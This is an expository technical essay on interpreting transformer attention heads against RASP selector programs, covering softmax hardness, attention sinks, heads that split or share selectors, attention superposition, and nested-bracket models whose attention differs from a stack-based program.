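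A softmax head can approximate `select_best` by adding a bonus to the logit of each matching token and a term that increases with position to the logit of every token. If that term increases by 3 per position, the most recent match gets at least 95% of the weight that goes to matches. But a non-matching token at the end of the string may be almost $n$ positions further right, which raises its logit by up to $3(n-1)$ relative to the match. The match bonus has to be larger than that, so 60 is enough for ten tokens but not for 100. The construction of Yang and colleagues uses $6n$. A trained head with a fixed bonus would therefore start to attend to recent non-matching tokens once the input is long enough.

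Sharpening attention by scaling up the logits can make the selected positions' shares less equal. Suppose two selected positions have logits 5.0 and 5.1, and all the others have logit 0. The two positions get 47.5% and 52.5% of the selected weight. Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the leak to other positions negligible, but the shares become 27% and 73%. Multiplying by 100 puts nearly all the weight on one position. As its logits grow, a head approaches average-hard attention only if the selected logits are exactly equal or the differences between them shrink at the same time.

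### Does training make attention harder?

Weiss and colleagues justified RASP's uniform weights with evidence from *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020). Merrill and colleagues observe that a transformer's parameters tend to grow during training. In 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, their overall size grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. If the query and key weights both double while the vectors they multiply stay the same size, the logits quadruple, so a gap of 2 between logits becomes 8. Merrill and colleagues prove that if all parameters keep growing at the same rate, the network converges to one with average-hard attention.

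To find out how far trained models had moved in this direction, they multiplied all the parameters by 1,000 and measured the cosine similarity between the internal vectors before and after. A value of 1 means that the vectors still point in the same direction. In the last layer, the similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. For randomly initialised models it was about 0, except for T5. Smaller language models with 38 million parameters reached 1.00.

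In the small models, Merrill and colleagues also counted how many positions each head attended to. Most heads attended either to about one position or to about 41, the average number available. A head that attends to one position looks like a selector with one true entry per row, and a head that attends to all available positions looks like the uniform selector. However, they counted positions after enlarging the models' parameters, which makes attention hard by construction. The count therefore shows how many positions would receive attention in the limit, but not how much weight the trained heads put on them.

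The Gemma measurements suggest that training often stops well short of this limit. Veličković and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Errors in the training labels could keep the parameters from growing indefinitely. Also, once a head is sharp enough for the training data, pushing the unselected logits down further hardly reduces the loss, so the gradient vanishes. The second reason fits their small model, which had learned to attend sharply to sets of up to 16 items but not to larger ones.

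The two sets of findings are compatible. The total size of the parameters can grow without the query-key products growing in every head, and similar internal vectors don't require identical attention weights. Together, the findings indicate that many heads become hard enough for the inputs they were trained on, but only some have enough margin to stay hard on much longer ones.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis of a simplified model, that the heads go through an unspecialised phase and then align with different signals one after another. The study doesn't test how hard the attention becomes, but its finding is a reason not to reject a program just because its selector is missing from an early checkpoint.

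Sharp attention also doesn't guarantee a match. *SSA* (2025) describes how softmax attention can collapse onto a single token because the input has a large magnitude, whether or not that token is relevant to the task. If a model represents large numbers by large vectors, a head might attend to the largest number in almost every row. The head would look like a hard selector on test lists where the selected position usually holds the largest number. Testing it on lists where the selected number is small would reveal the difference.

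### Weights that carry a count

In some programs, the exact weights are the result of the computation. The histogram program, for example, gets its counts from the weight on the BOS token, §. On "§aabbaabb", a query at an a selects five of the nine positions, § and the four a's. With a gap of $g$ over the four b's, the weight on § is

$$A_{§} = \frac{e^g}{5e^g + 4}$$

and the count comes out as

$$\frac{1}{A_{§}} - 1 = 4 + 4e^{-g}$$

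With perfectly hard attention, the weight is 1/5 and the count is exactly 4. With a gap of 5, the weight is slightly lower and the count is 4.03.

Each unselected position adds $e^{-g}$ to the count, which is 0.0067 for a gap of 5. If a string contains four a's and 96 other letters, the program computes 4.65 instead of 4, which rounds to 5. But these additions can only increase the count, so an MLP that rounds down still gets the right answer with up to 148 unselected positions. A trained MLP can learn whatever rounding works for the training lengths, so correct answers don't show that the head is nearly hard.

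Turning the heatmap into a yes/no map would destroy the signal in the BOS column. If we set every weight above 0.1 to 1 and every other weight to 0, a letter that occurs once gives § a weight of 1/2 and a letter that occurs four times gives it 1/5, but both become 1. A letter that occurs ten times has weights of only 1/11, so its row becomes all zeros, even if the head follows the selector perfectly. Thresholding may help show which positions a head reads from, but the comparison for a counting program has to use the original weights. Replacing the head's attention with one-hot attention would remove the count for the same reason.

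Weiss and colleagues suggest that counting may explain some of the attention that language models pay to separator tokens. A separator can act as a neutral position with a fixed signal, which becomes more diluted as a head selects more positions.

### Heads that rest on the first token

Many heads in language models put much of their weight on the first token or on a separator, whatever the text is about. Such a position is called an attention sink. An older explanation, which Weiss and colleagues cite from research on the language model BERT, is that a head attends to the sink when its function doesn't apply to the input. Attending to the sink would then be the softmax counterpart of an empty selector row. This works only if the value that the head copies from the sink is harmless, like the default value that `aggregate` returns for an empty row.

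High attention to a BOS token is compatible with at least three programs, which differ in how the weight on that token should change with the number of other positions the selector picks.

| Other positions selected | BOS used for counting | BOS used only for empty rows | Head always on BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0 | 1 |

These are the weights for perfectly hard attention. Rows with no selected positions can't distinguish the programs, so the test inputs need rows with one, two and several selected positions. A head that always attends to BOS in one data set may have had nothing to select there, so a third column that looks right on ordinary text may change on inputs that contain what the head responds to.

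The Tracr compiler implements the first two arrangements explicitly. It gives selected positions a logit of 1 and the others 0, except for the BOS token, which gets 1/2 for an ordinary `aggregate` and 1 for `selector_width`. It then multiplies every logit by 100. For `aggregate`, selected positions end up with a logit of 100, BOS with 50 and the rest with 0, so almost all the attention goes to the selected positions if there are any, and to BOS otherwise. A position whose logit is 50 below the highest gets about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ times as much weight, so the leak would be negligible even over a million tokens.

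The same arrangement is much less reliable with logits of the size found in Gemma. Suppose the selected position has a logit of 5, BOS has 2.5 and the rest have 0.

| | 10 positions | 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| One selected: weight on it | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| None selected: weight on BOS | 0.58 | 0.11 |

At 100 positions, the row with nothing selected is close to uniform, so the head would add a weak average of the whole input instead of a fixed default value. This would count as a mismatch with Tracr's version of the program, even though the head's logits follow the same order.

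Tracr's hard selectors also can't represent every "or". Adding the query-key matrices of two selectors gives a position a logit of 2 if it meets both conditions, 1 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. This works for "and", but "or" should give equal weight to all positions with a 1 or a 2, and after the logits are multiplied by 100, the positions with a 2 get practically all the attention. For example, on "aba" without a BOS token, the selector "same token or position 0" should split the first a's attention equally between positions 0 and 2. Position 0 gets practically all of it instead, because it meets both conditions and position 2 meets only one. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other single query-key matrix solves this in general when the two selectors read separate variables. Tracr therefore doesn't accept selectors combined in this way, and the programmer has to merge the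 variables first. In a trained model, a head that adds two conditions will similarly favour the positions that meet both, so its pattern will differ from the RASP target for "or" however large its logits are.

### Models trained with discrete attention

If a model's attention is hard from the beginning, no one has to decide how closely it must match a hard selector. Friedman, Wettig and Chen train such models in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Each variable gets its own part of the residual stream, and each categorical attention head learns a rule that assigns exactly one key to every query, with a weight of 1. Discrete choices have no useful gradient, so training adjusts a probability distribution over possible rules. The trained model converts directly into a readable program that people can debug with ordinary code-analysis tools.

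The resulting selectors are exact, but the method restricts what the model can learn. A head with one-hot attention can fetch a token, but it can't average over several positions, so it can't use the weight on BOS to count copies of a token. Friedman and colleagues found effective programs for several synthetic and real-world tasks, but training worked less well on longer inputs and often produced needlessly complicated programs. For many tasks, they could write a perfect program in the same format, but their training method failed to find it. According to Veličković and colleagues, training large transformers with hard attention also tends to work badly in practice.

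Huang and colleagues' decompiler avoids these problems because it works on ordinary softmax models and can include a head in the program even if its attention isn't hard.

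## What if several heads share one selector, or one head carries several?

The comparisons so far have paired one selector with one head, but selectors and heads don't always correspond one to one, even in RASP. In a trained model, two heads can split a selector between them, so that each scores badly against a program that correctly describes the pair. Two heads can also implement the same selector, so that removing either one makes the selector seem unimportant.

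### Counting the heads in a program

The Dyck-1 program, which checks brackets of one type, uses the selector `select(indices, indices, <=)` for three aggregates. Two of them compute the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far, and the third checks whether the balance was ever negative. Weiss and colleagues let aggregates in the same layer share a head if they use the same selector, so one head can compute both fractions. The third aggregate depends on the balance, so it needs a second head in the next layer with the same target pattern.

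There can also be more or fewer heads than selectors in the code. Without a BOS token, `selector_width` turns one selector into two, because a second head has to correct the count at position 0. But the double-histogram program joins two `select` calls with "and", and the combined selector needs only one head. The list of predicted patterns should therefore come from the aggregates, after merging those that share a selector and a layer.

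### One selector divided between two heads

Suppose a program computes `aggregate(same, indices)`, the average position of all copies of the current letter, where `same` is the same-token selector. In the trained model, head 1 follows `same` for the letters a to m and head 2 for n to z. Each head rests on the BOS token, §, when the current letter belongs to the other head. On "§anan", the rows look like this, with the columns in the order §, a, n, a, n:

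| Query | Target | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum without § |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, ½, 0, ½, 0 | 0, ½, 0, ½, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, 0, ½, 0 |
| n | 0, 0, ½, 0, ½ | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ½, 0, ½ | 0, 0, ½, 0, ½ |

Each head's total variation distance (TV) from the target is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, so its average is 0.5. Averaging the two patterns doesn't help, because every row then has half its weight on § and a TV of 0.5. Adding the two patterns and dropping the § column gives the target exactly.

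To see when this addition is legitimate, write down what the two heads add to the running vector at position $i$:

$$\sum_j A^{(1)}_{ij}\, x_j W^{(1)}_{OV} + \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\, x_j W^{(2)}_{OV}$$

Suppose that both value-output matrices write the same vector $u_j$ when they read the letter at position $j$, and that both write nothing when they read §. The expression becomes

$$\sum_{j \neq §} \left(A^{(1)}_{ij} + A^{(2)}_{ij}\right) u_j$$

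which is what a single head with the summed pattern would write. So there are two conditions. The heads must write the same thing from the letters, and § must contribute almost nothing.

In this example no letter gets weight from both heads, so the patterns would add up to the target even if the matrices disagreed, but the pair then wouldn't compute the program's aggregate. If head 2 writes on twice the scale of head 1, later layers receive 6 at each n in "§anan" instead of 3, the average position of the n's. They still receive the correct value, 2, at each a.

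The condition on § can be relaxed a little. If both heads write the same vector from §, every row gets that vector once from the resting head, and the next MLP can subtract it as a constant. Counting programs need this relaxed condition because they read the count from the weight on §. For a letter that occurs twice, one head of a split histogram puts 1/3 on § and the resting head puts 1, so subtracting 1 from the sum recovers the 1/3.

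### List-sorting heads that divide the numbers

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*) found a division of this kind in a model with one layer, two heads and no MLP. The model reads ten different numbers from 0 to 50, followed by a separator, then writes the numbers in increasing order. Like the decompiled sorting model, it repeatedly finds and copies the next larger number.

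They read the division from the weights, using each head's token-token table and a similar table for the value-output matrix. The second table shows how attending to each number changes the scores of the possible outputs. Where its diagonal is positive, the head copies the number it reads.

Early in training, the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the ranges separated, and each head copied only the numbers in its own contiguous blocks. The next number, not the current one, determines which head does the copying. If the list contains 10, 12 and 15 and the model has just written 10, the head whose block contains 12 copies 12 next. A head scored alone against "next larger number" should therefore be judged only on the rows whose answer lies in its blocks.

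Urdshals and Urdshals divided the relevant parts of the heads' query-key tables into nine regions. The five regions along the diagonal, where the next number is close to the current one, cover about 99% of the cases in the training data, and the mean loss in them is between 0.02 and 0.04. The other four matter only when the gap to the next number is large. One never occurs in the data, and the other three have mean losses between 0.30 and 0.62. So the division works well on typical lists but is less reliable for rare, large gaps, which an average score would hide. Across three random seeds, the number of blocks varied by at most one.

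The same architecture also learned other arrangements, depending on the lists it was trained on. In one series of experiments, Urdshals and Urdshals varied how much the gaps between neighbouring numbers differed from one another. The gaps averaged 4.0 to 5.2.

| Variance of the gaps | Arrangement of the two heads |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 6.8 | One head sorts, the other is almost switched off |
| 7.6 to 10.5 | One head copies, the other suppresses copying |
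| 10.8 to 11.0 | The heads divide the numbers |

All three arrangements use the "next larger number" selector, so a program for the task doesn't determine how many heads will follow it.

The middle row shows a risk of adding patterns. In a model of this type, trained on lists with smaller gaps, the two heads had similar query-key tables, but their value-output diagonals had opposite signs. Both heads would probably score well against the selector, and their summed pattern would look like a doubled match, even though one head partly cancels what the other writes. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy didn't change and the loss rose slightly. The suppressing head seems to adjust the copying head's output slightly, making correct predictions more confident.

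Models with three or four heads mixed these roles. In the three-head model, two heads divided the numbers between them and the third ended up suppressing copies over the whole range. In the four-head model, the roles changed late in training, after about 87,000 steps, and one head eventually did most of the sorting. Heads grouped together at one checkpoint may therefore need to be grouped differently at another.

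### Two heads with the same selector

Suppose two heads match the same selector perfectly and write the same output. The model chooses between two answers, and each head adds 5 to the score of the correct one.

| Heads left | Lead of the correct answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.993 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

When two heads share one selector, removing one of them leaves the model's choice unchanged. The same thing happens when a head matches a selector by accident and no later layer uses it. Only removing both heads can tell these cases apart. If the model's accuracy then drops to chance, the model was using the selector.

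In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) show how much this matters in a trained model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input is two labeled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of them. The labels change at random from input to input, so the model has to find the matching image and copy the label after it, as an induction head does. The model learned to do this with 99.99% accuracy.

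Singh and colleagues found that all eight heads in the second layer attended more to the correct label than to the other one, to varying degrees. Removing any head except the strongest, Head 3, had almost no effect on accuracy. They then kept one second-layer head at a time and switched off the rest. Head 3 alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together without it. How well a head did alone correlated with how strongly it attended to the correct label, but this correlation did not show up when they removed heads one at a time. They warn that such removals can lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function.

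The extra heads aren't necessary. When Singh and colleagues trained the model with only one second-layer head active, any one of the heads could learn the task, but more slowly. The first layer also had three heads that attended to the previous token, and each was enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Several heads therefore implemented each of the induction program's two selectors, and the heads in the two layers were not connected one to one.

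### Several conditions in one head

A single head can combine two selectors by adding their logits. With very hard attention, this works for "and" but not for every "or", for the reasons given in the previous section. With the moderate logits of a trained model, it has problems with "and" as well.

Let each condition add $g$ to the logit. If $k$ positions meet both conditions, $m$ meet exactly one and $r$ meet neither, the weight on the selected positions is

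$$w = \frac{k}{k + m e^{-g} + r e^{-2g}}$$

Keys that meet only one condition score $g$ below the selected ones, not $2g$, and there can be many of them. For example, a head might implement the selector "same token and earlier position" on a string of 100 letters. If the letter at position 60 has one earlier copy and two later ones, the keys that meet only one condition are the other 59 earlier positions, the current position and the two later copies. With $g = 5$, the earlier copy gets 70% of the attention weight. It would get over 99% if the head had a single condition with a gap of 10.

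When no position meets both conditions, the difference is larger. The selector's row is empty, but the highest logit is $g$, so the head spreads its attention over all the positions that meet one condition, as if the selector used "or" instead of "and". A BOS token with a logit of $1.5g$, between $g$ and $2g$, could draw the attention in these rows. But with $g = 5$ and 60 positions that meet one condition, it would get only about 17% of the weight.

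Adding logits works for "or" unless a row contains both a key that meets one condition and a key that meets two. Weiss and colleagues give the example `load1 or flip`, where `load1` selects position 1 in every row. On "hey", the first row selects position 1 through `load1` and position 2 through `flip`, so they get equal weight. In the middle row, both conditions select only position 1, so its higher logit doesn't take weight from another selected key.

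When a row mixes the two conditions, two separate heads come closer to the target than one. In the earlier example, "same token or position 0" on "aba", a single head that adds the conditions with $g = 5$ has a TV of 0.49 for the first a. If each condition has its own head, the average of the two patterns is (¾, 0, ¼). The target is (½, 0, ½), so the TV is 0.25. Position 0 still counts double because both heads attend to it.

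One can test from the attention weights alone how a head combines two conditions. Within a row, the difference between the logarithms of two weights equals the difference between the logits, because the softmax divides both weights by the same sum. Sort the keys by which conditions they meet and compare them with the keys that meet neither:

| Rule in the head | Both conditions | First only | Second only |
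|---|---|---|---|
| Added conditions | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A single "and" condition | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A single "or" condition | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A condition can also subtract from the logit, which gives "and not". Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does something like this with countries and cities. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities and claiming that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The head's query vectors for countries pointed away from its key vectors for their own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and were neutral towards those for other cities. The head followed this pattern much less consistently on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what it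 does.

Some heads follow unrelated selectors for different queries. One head in the same model, which helps keep track of line width, attends from each newline to an earlier newline, from the second part of a split word to the first, and from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model represents as two tokens. These rules barely interfere, because a given query token normally triggers only one of them. The head would score poorly against any one of the three selectors over all rows, so the score has to come from the rows where that selector picks something.

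Looking at examples is not enough to specify such a selector exactly. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that the individual examples had not suggested. The cutoff is at 1986 even though the tokenizer splits every year up to 1999 in the same way.

The number of selectors a head carries also depends on how one describes them. Another head picks out the answer to a multiple-choice question, and also responds to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue. A different set of features is active in each case, so by that measure the head seems to carry three selectors. But its key weights map nearly unrelated features for relevant content to similar vectors. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head follows one general rule, attending to whatever the model has marked as relevant, though they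 are not fully convinced.

### Attention spread over many heads

The split same-token heads are still easy to interpret one at a time. Attention superposition would be harder to interpret, where a layer implements more attention rules than it has heads by spreading each rule over several heads and using each head for several rules.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model in which two heads carry five attention patterns. The researchers generated the five patterns, each with its own value-output matrix, and trained the model to mix them into two heads and still reproduce their combined output. The five patterns formed a regular geometric arrangement over the two heads, but usually only if the value-output matrices were sparse. The model received the five patterns ready-made, so the experiment doesn't show that query and key weights would learn to produce such mixtures.

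In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer with 100,000 features, each of which moves information using its own weighted sum of the original heads' patterns. A version in which each feature had to use a single head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for superposition. The weights can also be negative, and many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no RASP selector can do.

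A group of heads may span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10. A single autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Lorsa, a method meant to separate the rules. It replaces the 12 heads in each layer of the language model Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, of which at most 64 are active at any token. Each small head writes in a single direction, and the new layer is trained to reproduce the old layer's output. Groups of 64 small heads share their query and key weights, because performance dropped sharply when the heads had much simpler query-key circuits.

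About 25% of the small heads corresponded to several original heads. One of them predicts "you" after words such as "thank" if that pair has occurred before, and it draws almost equally on two original heads in layer 5. Both are induction heads, so this example is closer to duplication than to a rule that can't be seen in any single head.

Because each small head writes in one direction, Lorsa splits a broad rule like induction into many pieces, including one for last names and one for abbreviations. In RASP terms, these pieces can share a selector but move different values, so the 25% also doesn't measure the share of selectors that several heads carry.

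Luger and colleagues say they still have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head but clear when you look at several together. The earlier results don't meet that standard, though they suggest that a model's attention is easier to describe when the description can combine heads.

### Testing a group without fitting it

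When a regression with free coefficients fits a mixture of heads to a selector, ten heads with linearly independent rows can exactly reproduce any target row over ten positions. Fitting over many inputs is harder, but the result still depends as much on the flexibility of the mixture as on the model. Searching over groups of heads has a similar problem, since a layer with 12 heads has 66 pairs, 220 triples and 4,095 groups in total.

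A combined pattern that needs no coefficients is the length of the vector that the whole group moves from position $j$ to position $i$:

$$C_{ij} = \left\lVert \sum_{h\ \text{in group}} A^{(h)}_{ij}\, x_j W^{(h)}_{OV} \right\rVert$$

One can compare $C$ with the target pattern after dividing each row by its sum. Contributions from heads that write the same thing add up, and contributions from heads that write opposite things cancel. If the heads write nothing from the BOS token, its entries in $C$ are zero. If the vector that the split heads write from § were one tenth as long as the one they write from a letter, the row for a in "§anan" would be about (0.09, 0.45, 0, 0.45, 0), with a TV of 0.09.

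The measure overstates how strongly a key is selected when the heads write an unusually long vector from it. $C$ also includes everything the heads move, whether or not the program uses it. The measure doesn't suit counting programs, because dividing the rows removes the count.

The test then goes as follows:

1. Fix a rule for membership before looking at any scores. For example, include each head in the allowed layer that puts more than half its weight on the selected positions in at least a tenth of the rows. This rule finds split heads and duplicates, but it can miss a selector that many heads share weakly. For that case, the whole layer is the one group that requires no choice.
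2. Apply the rule to one set of inputs and compute $C$ for the group on another. Report its score together with that of the best single head.
3. Repeat both steps for a rival selector, and compute $C$ for random groups of the same size. If they score about as well, the match doesn't favour the program.
4. Break the score down by token. Split heads should each match on their own tokens, while duplicates should match on the same ones.
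5. Replace the heads' outputs with their averages, first one head at a time and then for the whole group. Then restore the group and do the same to all the other heads in the layer.

| | One head removed | Group removed | Only the group kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split heads | Errors on that head's tokens | Errors on all tokens | Few errors |
| Duplicates | Little change | Errors on all tokens | Few errors |
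| Matching but unused | Little change | Little change | Many errors |

The prediction for split heads is the most informative one in this table. Removing head 1 should cause errors on a to m but not on n to z, and removing head 2 should do the reverse. A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce both results. The last column is less reliable, because a group that implements the selector can still fail when tested alone if the task needs other heads in the same layer.

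## Can a model solve the task with attention unlike the program's?

A transformer can solve a task with attention that looks nothing like the selectors of a correct program for it. The one-layer sorting models with near-uniform attention suggested this. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves it for nested brackets and shows it in trained models. The paper calls methods "myopic" if they look at a single attention pattern or weight matrix and ignore the rest of the network.

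### Nested brackets and the expected pattern

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets. With two types of bracket, "[()]" belongs to the language but "([)]" doesn't. A bounded Dyck language also limits how many brackets can be open at once. Most of the models that Wen and colleagues trained had to handle two types of bracket and up to four open brackets.

The model reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. The next bracket can be a closing bracket only if it matches the last unmatched opening bracket. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket that can follow is ")".

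A conventional parser keeps the open brackets on a stack and looks at the top one. The obvious RASP program imitates this by first computing the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets still open there. Each position then reads from the most recent opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, which needs `select_best`. In "([]", the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so the last position reads from "(". Wen and colleagues call this pattern stack-like. Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported it in trained attention heads in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported it with a mathematical construction in 2021.

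### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer with a causal mask and a start token. They assume that the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket there and its depth. They then ask what conditions the second layer must meet for the model to predict optimally on strings of any length.

The answer is that a matched pair must cancel out. The "[]" in "([]" has no bearing on what comes next, so it should have no net effect on the prediction. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's outputs at an opening bracket and its partner, and let $v_o$ and $v_c$ be the corresponding value vectors, each with its mean entry subtracted. If $q$ is the first layer's output at a closing bracket that acts as the query, cancellation means

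$$e^{\ell(q,o)}\, v_o + e^{\ell(q,c)}\, v_c = 0$$

where $\ell$ is the attention logit. The value vectors don't depend on the query, so the ratio of the two attention weights can't depend on it either. For any two closing brackets $q_1$ and $q_2$ that leave at least one bracket open, this gives the balance condition:

$$(q_1 - q_2)\, W_{QK}\, (o - c)^T = 0$$

If one closing bracket gives "[" twice as much attention weight as "]", every other closing bracket must do the same. The value vector of "]" must then be twice as long as that of "[" and point in the opposite direction.

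With two bracket types and four levels, six kinds of closing bracket can act as the query and 16 kinds of bracket can act as the key, which makes 96 logits. The balance condition imposes 40 equations on them, so 56 can still vary freely, and the condition does not favour the last unmatched bracket.

The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages in which one repeats part of a string:

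1. Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket and insert $\beta$ copies of a matched pair at a place where they fit. The correct prediction stays the same.
2. Up to a scale factor, the second head's output changes from $v$ to $v + \beta s$, where $s$ is the combined contribution of one pair.
3. The model then normalises this vector to length 1. If $s$ isn't zero, the result approaches $s/\lVert s\rVert$ as $\beta$ grows, and $v$ disappears from it.
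4. Only $v$ depended on the last unmatched bracket. A prefix that needs ")" and one that needs "]" therefore end up with the same prediction, and the model gets at least one of them wrong. So $s$ must be zero.

Besides the simplified first layer, the argument requires that the loss is optimal at every length and that every bracket's value vector is non-zero after the mean is subtracted. It also requires the normalisation to come directly after the attention, before the model adds the result to the running vector. For the usual GPT order, Wen and colleagues say a similar condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient for strings of unlimited length. In their own architecture, the condition is sufficient if the model has linearly independent bracket vectors and a wide enough six-layer MLP.

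No trained model is optimal at every length, so they also prove an approximate version. If the loss on strings of length $N$ is low enough, the effect of a matched pair, relative to that of a short reference prefix, is at most a constant divided by $N$. This condition is strict, because the permitted loss shrinks exponentially with $N$.

### Why uniform attention can suffice

If $W_{QK}$ is zero, the balance condition holds automatically and attention is uniform. The values then have to do all the work. Suppose the second layer has a separate direction for each type of bracket at each level. An opening bracket writes +1 in its direction, and the bracket that closes it writes −1. On "([]", this gives:

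| Position | Depth | Value |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | nothing |
| ( | 1 | +1 for "(" at level 1 |
| [ | 2 | +1 for "[" at level 2 |
| ] | 1 | −1 for "[" at level 2 |

The average over the four positions is 1/4 for "(" at level 1 and zero for everything else. Normalisation scales the 1/4 back up to 1, and the MLP looks up the bracket at the current depth and predicts ")". The stack-like target puts all its weight on "(", so the total variation distance between the two patterns is 0.75, and it approaches 1 as strings get longer.

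Imperfect cancellation shows up only on long strings. If "]" wrote −0.9 instead of −1, every "[]" would leave a remainder of 0.1. After ten such pairs, the total remainder would be as large as the signal for "(", and after 100 pairs it would be ten times as large. Normalisation would then reduce the signal from 1 to about 0.1.

The first layer can have uniform attention too. In "([]" with the start token, opening brackets make up 2/4 of the positions, closing brackets 1/4 and the start token 1/4. Subtracting the closing share from the opening share and dividing by the start token's share gives the depth, 1. Without a start token, uniform attention couldn't distinguish "(" from "((", because opening brackets make up all the positions in both.

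Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these predicted the closing bracket with over 99% accuracy. The method can even be written as a RASP program:

```
so_far     = select(indices, indices, <=)
left[b, l] = aggregate(so_far, opens[b, l] - closes[b, l])
```

`opens[b, l]` is 1 at an opening bracket of type b on level l, and `closes[b, l]` is 1 at a bracket that closes one. With two types and four levels, a single head computes eight aggregates. Its uniform attention pattern is hard to interpret only if you expect a stack.

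### Attention patterns in the trained models

These constructions show that other solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer, mostly with vectors of 50 numbers, on strings shorter than 28 brackets. They measured how often a model predicted a closing bracket correctly from everything before it. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training.

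Most second-layer attention patterns in Wen and colleagues' models were not stack-like. They base this on heatmaps with the last unmatched brackets marked, and report neither the proportion of stack-like patterns nor a score against the stack-like target. The patterns changed with the random seed, the learning rate and the position encoding.

One group of these models could not have followed the stack-like selector exactly, because Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer's output with fixed vectors for type and depth. The strings "()[()" and "[](()" both end in ")" at depth 1 and contain a "(" and a "[" at depth 1, so in such a model the last position has the same attention logits for those two brackets in both strings. But to match the selector, it should attend to "[" in the first string and "(" in the second. Evidence about which attention patterns training tends to produce therefore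 has to come from the models with an ordinary first layer.

For those, Wen and colleagues measured how much the attention patterns differed between 40 random initialisations. They used the sum of squared differences between two attention matrices on a string of 16 brackets.

| Model | Average difference in the second layer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, without position encoding | 2.27 |
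| Fixed vectors for type and depth | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

So ordinary models with the same architecture and accuracy have attention patterns that differ from one another almost as much as random patterns do. At most a few of these models can closely match any given selector. But the low value in the third row doesn't mean the patterns there are stack-like, since models can agree with one another and still differ from the program.

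Another set of models, with a slightly different architecture, suggests that the disagreement is mainly in the later layers. The differences were only 0.05 to 0.23 in the first layer, compared with 5 to 9 in the second and about 24 to 26 in the third, for models that had one. Random patterns differed by 3.33. Trained heads can differ by more than that because they can concentrate on different positions, while random rows are fairly spread out. In the three-layer models, first-layer attention was close to uniform, as expected of a head that computes depth. The first step of the stack program may therefore describe these models even though the second doesn't.

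### Balance and longer strings

The same models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Wen and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on these long strings with its balance violation, the average effect of a matched pair divided by that of the short reference prefix. Among the models with fixed vectors for type and depth, those with larger violations were less accurate.

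They then added a term to the training loss that penalises any difference between the model's outputs on a string and its outputs on the same string preceded by one to four nested pairs of brackets. This reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on long strings. However, the term directly rewards ignoring finished brackets, which long strings require, so the result doesn't show that balanced attention caused the improvement in accuracy.

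The correlation also depends on the training data. It appeared in models trained on complete strings but not in models trained on strings that could end with brackets still open. The extra loss term helped in both cases.

Unlike a heatmap, the balance violation accounts for the value vectors, so it can be low for a head with uniform attention and high for one with a tidy pattern. All correct solutions of this kind have a low balance violation, whichever selector they use.

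### Judging a model by one weight matrix

Wen and colleagues also consider any transformer with $L$ layers and a second one with $4L$ wider layers and random weights. They prove that, with high probability, the second can be made to closely approximate the first by only setting some of the second transformer's individual weights to zero.

Only $2L$ of the random network's layers are needed to imitate the original. The others can be anywhere in the network and pass their input on almost unchanged. Any one weight matrix can be in one of these unneeded layers, so pruning the network to imitate two entirely different transformers can leave that matrix identical in both cases. You therefore can't identify the imitated transformer from that matrix alone.

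The result shows what is possible, but trained networks don't normally arise by pruning random ones. It also doesn't apply to methods that examine the whole network, such as the decompiler that multiplies matrices along whole paths, because the two pruned networks must differ somewhere else. Wen and colleagues say their findings don't contradict attempts to work out a particular model's complete circuit.

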